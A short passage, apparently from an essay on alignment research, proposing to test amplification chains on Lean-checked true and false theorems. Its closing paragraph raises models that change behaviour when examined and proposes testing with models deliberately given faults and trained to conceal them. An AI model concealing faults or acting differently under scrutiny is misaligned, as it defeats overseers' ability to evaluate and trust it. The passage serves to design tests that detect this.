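Testing a chain requires knowing which claims are true. Machine-checked mathematics makes this possible even beyond human ability, because Lean can establish whether a statement is true even if nobody follows the proof. Researchers could pair new theorems with altered versions that Lean has shown to be false, hide the Lean files, and test whether the chain can tell them apart. They would start with theorems that graduate students can prove and continue to ones that no person has proved. If the chain's accuracy held steady past that point, supporters of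 amplification would have evidence they now lack. If it fell towards 50 percent, the researchers would know at which link the chain had failed.

A good result in mathematics might not carry over to safety, because a model, unlike a false theorem, might change its behaviour when someone examines it. The researchers would have to repeat the test with models that had been deliberately given faults and instructed or trained to conceal them.
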